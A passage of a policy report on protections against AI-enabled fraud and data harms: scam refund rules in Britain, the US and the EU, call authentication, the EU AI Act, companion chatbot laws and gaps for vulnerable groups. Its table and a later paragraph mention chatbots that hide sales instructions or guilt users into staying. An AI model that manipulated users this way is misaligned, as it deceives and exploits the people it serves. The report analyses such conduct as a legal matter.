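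Victims also have to ask for a refund, and only about half do. If those who ask lose about as much as those who don't, the 65% amounts to roughly a third of all losses. The true share is probably higher, because people are more likely to claim for large sums.

Individual banks return between 21% and 94% of the money their customers lose to scams. Some of this variation comes from differences in record-keeping and in the kinds of scam their customers face. But banks also make different decisions about similar customers. One bank rejected more than a quarter of claims because of the customer's lack of care, while others rejected none on that ground. The share of claimants judged vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across banks. Former members of the voluntary code returned 48% to 94% of losses and other firms returned 21% to 45%, so a customer's choice of bank affects how well they are protected.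 The regulator plans to consult on making banks more consistent.

The gaps matter most for investment frauds, where the money often passes through a crypto exchange or the victim's own account elsewhere. The rule doesn't cover these payments unless the criminal controlled that account. British scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The 13-month deadline is also a problem, because victims in 594 investment cases handled by Refundee, a firm that pursues refunds, took about 18 months on average to report. Refundee's clients may be unusually slow to report, but many of them would have missed the deadline. Frontier Economics could not yet assess investment fraud, so the rule's effect on the largest category of AI-related loss is unknown.

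### The United States

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 requires banks to refund most electronic transfers that somebody else made without the customer's permission. A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days loses at most $50. The law generally does not cover transfers that customers make themselves, even if someone tricked them into it.

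If a scammer uses a cloned voice to convince a grandmother that her grandson is in jail, whether she can get her money back depends largely on who makes the transfer. She can recover it if she reads out a security code and the caller uses it to empty her account, but usually not if she sends the money herself through the bank's app. The law offers little help with investment fraud, which causes the largest losses, because the victim typically makes every payment.

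Some banks refund more than the law requires. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, has required its members to refund victims of certain impostor scams since 2023. The federal consumer regulator sued Zelle's operator and three banks over fraud in December 2024 and dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general brought a similar case in August 2025.

Reporting a scam to the bank is still worthwhile. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher among victims who told their bank than among those who reported elsewhere. Reporting may not explain the whole difference, since people whose money is recoverable, such as victims of card fraud, may be more likely to contact their bank.

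### The EU's new payment rules

More than 10% of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Current EU law requires Irish banks to refund unauthorised payments, as American banks must. A new Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law, would add refunds for one kind of scam in which customers authorise the payment themselves. EU governments backed it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote should follow on 14 December.

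The refunds start 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, that means about November 2028.

The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives consumers a full refund when a scammer poses as their bank through a channel that appears to belong to it, such as a faked phone number. The customer must promptly tell the bank and the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. Unlike the British rule, the EU rule has no £85,000 limit, but it covers far fewer scams and does not refund someone who pays a fake grandson, police officer or investment adviser.

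Two other articles may help some of these victims. A bank must suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets the payment through anyway, it must bear the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently. It must also be able to show that both banks monitored the transaction. An unusual payment alone is not enough to justify suspicion. A grandmother might therefore recover savings she sent to an account her bank already had reason to distrust, but courts will have to decide how strong the reasons for suspicion must be.

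The regulation also improves the payment limits that customers can set. If somebody raises a limit remotely, the higher limit takes effect only after four hours. Customers can shorten this delay or turn it off, but that change is also delayed. Four hours is longer than most panicked phone calls last, but much shorter than an investment fraud that goes on for weeks.

### Checking the payee's name

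Before sending a transfer, many banks compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. British banks began doing this in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to do it since October 2025. Portugal's system checked 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief. The new regulation extends the check to every credit transfer, starting six months after the refunds begin. If a bank fails to carry out the check properly and the payment goes wrong as a result, the bank must refund the money.

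A name check works well against a false invoice with the right company name but the wrong account number. It works less well against a caller who explains away the mismatch, for example by saying the account is in a solicitor's name. It also won't catch an account opened in the name of a fake investment firm, because the names will match. Customers can usually still pay after a warning, so the check protects those who stop. The largest British banks had used name checks for years before the refund rule, and Britain still lost £460 million to authorised scams in 2023.

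### Making platforms pay

Banks see a scam only at the end, when the victim pays. According to regulator figures cited by Frontier Economics, 69% of British scam cases began on online platforms, and these made up 30% of the money lost. Phone calls and texts accounted for 12% of cases and 31% of the money. The British rule puts the whole cost on payment firms, so platforms and phone companies have no comparable reason to act.

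The EU's regulation moves some of this cost to platforms. If a platform knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it, it must compensate any bank that has to refund a victim as a result. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes this as building on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Platforms owe money only for unauthorised payments and for scams in which somebody posed as the bank. A victim who sees a deepfake celebrity advertising a trading scheme and pays into it has no right to a refund under the impersonation rule, so the bank normally has nothing to reclaim from the platform.

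Under a different article, the largest platforms and search engines must ask anyone who advertises a financial service for proof of authorisation, make a reasonable attempt to check it, and refuse the advert if they get none. This should make it harder to advertise a fake fund, but it doesn't affect a stranger who starts a conversation on a dating app and moves it to a private group, which is how many large losses begin.

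### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams once the government has brought their sector under it. Companies that fail to do so face large fines and may have to compensate victims. Refunds are not automatic, so victims may have to show that a company broke its duty. The fall in Australian losses in 2024 came before this law, so it is not evidence of the law's effect.

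Singapore's framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing frauds in which a criminal uses stolen login details. The bank pays if it neglected a listed duty. If the bank met its duties but the phone company neglected one, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. One duty is a 12-hour pause on high-risk activities after a customer sets up a new digital security token. The framework does not cover payments that customers make themselves.

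Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account, for up to 30 days at first, if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer. The order is a last resort for people who will not believe the police or their family. No other measure in this section stops a victim who is determined to pay. The order also lets the state keep adults from spending their own money, and a mistaken one could block a legitimate investment. No published evaluation seems to have separated its effect from that of Singapore's other anti-scam measures.

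### Stopping the call

US phone companies have two main defences against scam calls, caller authentication and blocking. Large companies have had to use authentication on the internet-based parts of their networks since 2021. When a customer makes a call, their phone company attaches a signed statement of how confident it is that the caller is entitled to use the displayed number. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use it to label or block the call.

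The signature is reliable only if the phone company that adds it has properly checked the number. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network, had signed them with the highest level of confidence without properly checking the number. It later paid a $1 million penalty, and the federal phone regulator, the FCC, fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that automated calls with AI-made voices, like other robocalls, need the recipient's consent.

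Older network equipment strips the caller ID signature from many calls on the way. A criminal who rents a number legally gets a valid signature, because it shows who may use the number, not what the caller intends. These signatures don't apply to WhatsApp voice calls.

Calls can be easier to block when they come from abroad but display a domestic number. Since 2023 Finland has required operators to stop such calls when they show a Finnish mobile number, unless the phone really is abroad. The EU's new payment regulation will require phone companies to take measures against faked caller numbers.

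The evidence is suggestive at best. US complaints about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but enforcement against robocallers increased at the same time, criminals moved to text messages, and people may have tired of complaining. Australian phone companies have reported blocking more than two billion scam calls since 2020, but criminals can place calls by the million, so that figure doesn't show how much money the blocking saved people.

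### The EU's ban on manipulation

Fraud was already a crime before AI. Legal persuasion by a machine had fewer limits, and the EU's AI Act is the first major law to address it directly. Article 5 has banned certain AI systems since February 2025. For manipulation, all of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
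3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit a person's weakness due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but again only if significant harm is likely.

The table applies this test to cases from earlier sections. Its results are an interpretation of the text, since no court seems to have ruled on a similar case.

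| Case | Manipulative or deceptive? | Significant harm? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned grandson asks for savings | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the caller is already committing fraud |
| A bookshop chatbot hides its instructions to sell | Yes | No, the price of a book | Probably not |
| A campaign's chatbot hides its aim | Yes | Unclear, a changed vote | Unclear |
| A companion app makes a user feel guilty about leaving | Probably | Depends on the money, time and distress over months | Sometimes |
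| A chatbot argues openly and accurately for a policy | No | No | No |

The fourth condition excludes ordinary advertising from the ban, along with most small manipulations, even those a company repeats with millions of people. Other laws may cover some of these. EU consumer law and US trade law both forbid hidden advertising, so the secretive bookshop would probably be breaking the law anyway.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but several countries were late to appoint theirs. No fine for manipulation under Article 5 seems to have been announced. Companies may have dropped planned features because of the ban, but nobody has measured this.

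### Labels that the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. New systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark their output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one.

Uptake is high because Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes companies responsible for telling people they are dealing with an AI. But in the British experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive. Disclosing its intent did, and Article 50 does not require that. The labels could help more where people really can't tell, such as on a company's automated phone line, but scammers will ignore the requirement.

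### American rules for chatbots

In the United States, the states have acted first, mainly to protect users of companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person, and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires similar notices for users the company knows to be minors and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

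In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and make money from the time users spend with them. The agency used the orders to gather information and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging harm to children. The company's app was among those in the audit of replies to users saying goodbye.

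None of these laws has a published evaluation. The reminders resemble the identity label, and most companion users know that the companion is software, so the requirement to handle a crisis safely may matter more. The two state laws do not directly forbid apps from making users feel guilty for leaving, a practice the audit found.

### Rules on profiling

A rule against profiling protects everyone only if it stops the company before anyone complains, as some rules do. The EU bans online platforms from profiling minors to target adverts at them, and from using sensitive data such as health or religion to target adverts at anyone. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data since October 2025, even with the person's consent. California's DROP, by contrast, protects only residents who sign up, and at least 98% have not.

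The AI Act also bans building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The American firm Clearview AI built such a database, and its case shows how hard it is to enforce a rule against a company abroad. From 2022 onwards, authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that EU laws apply to it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, the company had not stopped the practice.

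Governments can more easily influence companies that have users, offices and income in their territory. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a claim under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before recording the shape of someone's face. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face records of more than a billion people, citing public concern and unclear rules. Texas later obtained $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same practice. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the deletion, which covered far more people than any deletion request has and required nothing from them.

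Italy's privacy authority has acted against a companion chatbot on similar grounds. In 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. In its final decision in 2025, it fined the company €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check users' ages.

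## Who is left unprotected

Self-protection measures fail people who lack time, money, skill, a private device or someone they trust. Refunds, built-in protections and bans don't depend on these things, but they fail people whose loss is outside a rule's scope or definitions, or outside the country where it applies. Some people get little from either. For example, a woman whose husband knows her passcode can't keep him out with a passkey, and rules that refund scam victims don't cover money he moves himself.

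### A fake agency in Chicago

Most figures on fraud come from victims who know they were deceived and are willing to say so. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, instead tried a fake scam, without warning, on 644 people in the Chicago area who belonged to a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was 85.6. In autumn 2021 they received letters, and some also received emails, from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force". A live agent phoned each of them up to twice, said there was suspicious activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked them to confirm personal details.

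Of the participants, 203 (31.5%) engaged, counting everyone who answered the phone or called the agency. Nearly half of them were sceptical and gave out no personal information. The other 106 (16.4% of all participants) either talked without scepticism or confirmed or gave out personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

Only 17 people called the number in the letter or email, but 12 of them believed the agent or gave out information. They had called back, in a sense, but on a number that the "scammer" supplied.

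The experiment doesn't show how many participants would have lost money, because nobody asked them for any. Yu and colleagues think the real danger is greater than the results suggest, because their agent applied no pressure and their participants were unusually well educated. But the 106 included people who had only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which is a smaller step than handing over savings.

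The people who believed the agent knew less about scams and scored lower on financial literacy than the sceptics, but they were not noticeably lonelier, poorer or older. Teaching them might therefore help, although the training trials suggest the gain would be small.

### Who loses money, by age

Younger people lose money to online fraud more often than older people, but their losses are typically smaller. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 US adults in April 2025 (*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*), about a quarter of those under 30 had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, people aged 19 and under reported a loss in 51% of their complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared with 21% for people aged 80 and over. The median loss was $189 in the younger group and $1,650 in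 the older one.

Older people also report more scams that they spotted before losing money, which lowers the share of their reports that mention a loss. But the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) adjusts for population size and still finds that they report losing money less often than younger adults. In AARP's survey, by contrast, 41% of people aged 50 and over had been victims at some time, against 35% of younger adults. But that survey also counted misuse of personal information, and older people have had more years in which to become victims.

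*New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that people aged 60 and over told the FTC they lost about $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. The median loss for those aged 80 and over was $2,000. Just 6% of the loss reports, each for more than $100,000, made up 70% of the money. Since there were about 123,000 loss reports in total, that is some 7,400 reports averaging roughly $280,000 each.

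These figures are incomplete. Only about 46% of fraud reports gave the person's age (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Most victims never report the fraud, and the FTC estimates the true cost to older adults at about $13 billion to $119.5 billion.

So far, AI does not seem to have shifted internet crime losses towards older people. AARP's *New FBI Report* states that people aged 60 and over lost $352 million, or 39% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Their share of all reported internet crime losses was almost the same, at 37%.

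Protection is weakest for very small and very large losses. Someone who loses $189 may not think a claim is worth the trouble, and Britain's refund rule lets the bank deduct up to £100 from the refund. A loss of $280,000 is far above the rule's £85,000 limit. Warnings also tend to overlook the young. In a Pew Research Center survey, 84% of adults thought people aged 65 and over were very or extremely likely to fall for an online scam, but only 22% thought so of people aged 30 and under.

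### When memory or judgement declines

Of the 82 Chicago participants with dementia, 19 spoke to the agent, and 15 of those believed the agent or gave out information. Among the 184 people without dementia who spoke to the agent, 91 did the same. Nineteen people is a small number, but the difference is what one would expect. A person who forgets the code word, or forgets having agreed on one, can't use it, so it is better to make arrangements while the person can still understand and agree to them.

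The main legal arrangement is a power of attorney that remains valid after the person loses the ability to decide (a "durable" power in the United States, a "lasting" one in England). It lets someone the person has chosen deal with the bank for them. But it doesn't normally stop the person from making payments, so a scammer can still trick them into sending money. Payment limits, call filtering and a trusted contact are therefore worth setting up at the same time. The bank may also be able to alert a relative to every large payment, or let the relative view the account without moving money. US brokerage rules allow, but don't require, a firm to hold a suspicious withdrawal for several weeks if it believes somebody is exploiting an older or impaired customer.

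Theft by the chosen relative is easier to notice if a second person receives the bank statements. No trial seems to have measured how much money any of these arrangements saves.

They also assume that the person has a suitable relative. The FTC found that somebody else had filed about 16% of the 2024 fraud reports for people aged 80 and over, with a median loss of $6,000. Victims who have nobody to file for them may never appear in the figures. A senior centre can fill part of this gap. *Helping Older Adults Fight Scams Through the Power of Community*, from the American charity the National Council on Aging, describes one in California where people who feel embarrassed in front of their families can ask whether a message is genuine. One woman had been to similar workshops and still hadn't heard of voice cloning. The charity runs these sessions with JPMorgan Chase and gives no figures on whether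 they prevent losses.

### A partner with the passcode

Nearly all security advice assumes that the attacker is a stranger. But the attacker may be a partner, or an adult child who helps with the computer, and that person may have access to the phone, know the passcode and pay the bill.

| Standard advice | What someone with access can do |
|---|---|
| Use a passkey | Unlock the phone with the passcode, or add their own fingerprint |
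| Turn on login codes | Read the codes on a shared tablet |
| Use an encrypted app | Read the messages on the phone, or link a laptop to the account |
| Agree on a code word | Use it, because they already know it |
| Freeze your credit | Lift the freeze using the victim's inbox and personal details |
| Change the password | See the alert, and demand to know why |

The case in the last row, an abusive partner, is the most dangerous. Locking out a stranger ends the problem, but an abusive partner may respond with violence, so any change needs planning with a domestic violence organisation first. Someone who is leaving usually needs a new device and new accounts, because restoring photos from an old phone may also restore the shared account.

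Under US payment rules, if a woman has given her husband her bank card and PIN, his withdrawals generally count as authorised until she tells the bank that he no longer has permission. She may not be able to do that safely while she lives with him.

Some laws do help survivors of abuse. The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires phone companies to move a survivor's line off a contract shared with the abuser within two business days of a valid request. That keeps the abuser from seeing new calls on the bill, but the survivor has to know about the law and provide evidence of the abuse.

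### Children and companion chatbots

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Most of the advice on resisting persuasive chatbots doesn't suit teenagers. Researchers tested the warnings on adults who talked to a chatbot for a few minutes about politics or shopping, whereas a lonely 13-year-old may talk to the same character every night, and may like it because their parents aren't listening.

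Parents can limit hours and keep devices out of bedrooms, but this helps only children whose parents know about the app. Laws cover more children, but California's reminders go only to users the company knows are minors, and a child can enter a false date of birth. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, but children can move to apps with weaker age checks. Refund rules rarely help because the harm usually doesn't involve a payment.

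### Little English or little money

Poorer people are more likely to lose money to online scams. In a Pew Research Center survey, 26% of lower-income adults had lost money this way, compared with 20% of middle-income and 15% of upper-income adults. Across all income groups, 30% of those who had lost money said it hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount.

Direct evidence on people with little English is scarce. The same survey found that 59% of Hispanic adults said they knew at least a fair amount about avoiding scams, against 75% of White adults, but ethnicity is a poor stand-in for language. A bank's warning doesn't help a customer who can't read it, while a scammer with a language model can write fluently in the customer's own language. In Britain, poor English can count as a sign of vulnerability, which would exempt a customer from the refund rule's care test, but banks decide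 who is vulnerable, and their decisions vary enormously.

In *Fraud in Focus*, Carla Sanchez-Adams (2025) of the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, described further gaps in American payment law to Congress. She said the federal rule that makes banks refund money taken with a copied debit card doesn't cover electronic food benefit cards. Banks also claim that wire transfers between banks are exempt.

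Sanchez-Adams warns that overaggressive fraud software shuts innocent customers out of their accounts, sometimes for long periods and without an explanation. Customers without savings elsewhere may miss the rent. This harm is easy to overlook. In a March 2026 AARP survey of 1,032 adults aged 50 and over, 97% said it was important to require banks and payment apps to stop suspicious transactions and warn customers. Answers to a question about wrongly frozen accounts might have been more divided.

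### Workers, migrants and benefit claimants

Advice to share less doesn't help people who must share data to get a job, a visa or a benefit. In 2021, Amazon delivery drivers in the US had to sign a consent form for AI cameras in their vans or lose their work. Since June 2025, the US government has told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public, the opposite of what privacy guides recommend.

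For people claiming benefits, the danger is often a wrong inference about them. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A model it used to choose which applications to check rated applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Parents couldn't have protected themselves by being careful, because they had to state their nationality and didn't know how the authority was using it. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, years after the damage began.

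A ban can protect people without requiring them to refuse anything. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A warehouse worker in Poland is therefore protected without risking an argument with a manager, but workers in most of the United States have no equivalent protection.

### Twenty address books

A careful person can't protect data that other people hold about them. Suppose a woman never gives her phone number to any app, but 20 friends, relatives and colleagues have it saved. If each of them independently has a 10% chance of letting a particular app copy their contacts, the app has about an 88% chance of getting her number (1 − 0.9^20). If she persuades half of them never to share their contacts, the chance only falls to about 65%.

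When people share their address books with an app, it collects more than phone numbers. One friend may have saved a woman as "Anna physio", which reveals her job, and the overlap between address books shows who her family and colleagues are. Tagged photos reveal similar information, along with her face and where she was.

An erasure request can remove the number, but it returns when another friend uploads their contacts, unless the company keeps a list of numbers to reject. Meta has offered a tool that does this, but people have to give Meta the number to use it. Software changes do more, such as the iPhone option, available since 2024, to share only selected contacts with an app, which could lower that 10% for every friend at once. Regulators can also act for people who aren't customers. Ireland's privacy authority fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, partly for failing to tell non-users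 how it handled their numbers. WhatsApp challenged the decision.

### Does advice to individuals widen the gaps?

Critics of advice to individuals argue that educated and better-off people follow it first, so it increases inequality. Whether it does depends on who follows the advice and how much harm each group suffers to begin with. The table starts from the shares of lower-income and upper-income adults who had lost money in Pew Research Center's survey, and applies a hypothetical protective measure that halves the risk for everyone who uses it.

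| Situation | Lower-income victims per 100 | Upper-income victims per 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Advice followed by 20% of poorer and 40% of richer people | 23.4 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Advice followed by 40% of poorer and 20% of richer people | 20.8 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Default that reaches everyone | 13 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The gap in victims between richer and poorer people widens only if richer people follow the advice more than about 1.7 times as often (26 ÷ 15). If the difference is smaller, the gap shrinks a little, because poorer people have more to gain.

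There is little evidence on who uses privacy protections. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, but knowing what a platform did with their data predicted protective action better than concern did. Older and less educated people took fewer protective steps, as critics would expect, but people on lower incomes took more than those on higher incomes.

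The income result deserves some caution. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its poorer members may be more comfortable online than poorer people in general, and the survey left out anyone who doesn't use AI. It also measured behaviour at only one point in time, so it can't show whether advice had widened any gap. California's deletion platform could provide a better test, but its published sign-up figures aren't broken down by income, education or age.

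The claim is therefore plausible for education and age but unproven for income. Whether it holds also depends on how people receive the advice. The media literacy course in Bihar used schools to reach families that a leaflet or website would probably have missed.

Income will matter more if companies charge for privacy. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical AI plans, their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. That is about $134 a year, which a poorer user who cares just as much about privacy may be unable to afford.

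### When the state or the platform is the threat

A strong reason not to rely on institutions is that the institution may be the attacker. A government that writes a ban can also write exceptions to it, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. Refund schemes don't help a journalist whose government reads their messages. Encryption helps because it works whether or not the government approves. Tracker blockers and locally run AI models likewise work without any company's consent.

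The case for personal tools is convincing for the content of messages but much weaker for records such as licence-plate scans and benefits files, which those tools can't control. Governments can also make the tools harder to get. Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store in April 2024 on the government's orders.

This argument is not a reason to prefer advice to defaults. WhatsApp's encryption protects more people from their governments than any guide for activists, because it is on by default. Default encryption also hides the people who need it most, since if only dissidents encrypted their messages, using encryption would be enough to identify them.

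### Gaps by group and approach

The ratings below are judgements based on current evidence and rules. "Refunds" covers both the British and American rules.

| Group | Personal measures | Defaults in products | Refunds | Legal bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | Partly: checks work if people remember them under pressure | Partly: call blocking misses numbers that criminals rent legally | Partly: up to £85,000 in Britain, usually nothing in the US if the victim pays | Not covered: scammers already break the law |
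| People with cognitive impairment | Partly: only with arrangements made early | Partly: a bank can hold a payment if it notices something odd | Partly: Britain can waive the care test, but somebody must make the claim | Partly: the EU bans AI that exploits disability, if significant harm is likely |
| People watched by a partner or relative | Not covered: the watcher has the device and the passcode | Partly: phones warn of hidden trackers but accept anyone with the passcode | Not covered: a shared card usually counts as permission | Partly: stalking is a crime, but reporting it may be dangerous |
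| Children using companions | Partly: depends on a parent who knows about the app | Partly: a false date of birth defeats many age limits | Not covered: the harm is rarely a payment | Partly: a few places have rules, some only for known minors |
| People with little English | Partly: a callback works in any language, but people must first find advice they can read | Partly: blocking a call needs no reading, but a warning does | Partly: claims are harder to make | Partly: bans apply to everyone, but complaining takes help |
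| People on low incomes | Partly: many checks are free, but spare time and new devices are not | Covered for messages and blocked calls, which cost nothing extra | Partly: US protection leaves out food benefit cards | Partly: the EU bans AI that exploits poverty, if significant harm is likely |
| Workers, migrants and benefit claimants | Not covered: refusing can cost the job, visa or benefit | Not covered: the employer or the state chooses the settings | Not covered: the harm is a decision, not a scam payment | Partly: the EU bans emotion recognition at work, with exceptions |
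| People whose data others reveal | Not covered: they don't control other people's phones | Partly: friends can share selected contacts, if they choose to | Not covered: no payment takes place | Partly: erasure rights apply after the upload |
| People whose state or platform is the threat | Partly: encryption protects content, but not records they must provide | Partly: default encryption lasts only while the law allows it | Not covered: no payment takes place | Partly: courts can restrain a platform more easily than a security service |
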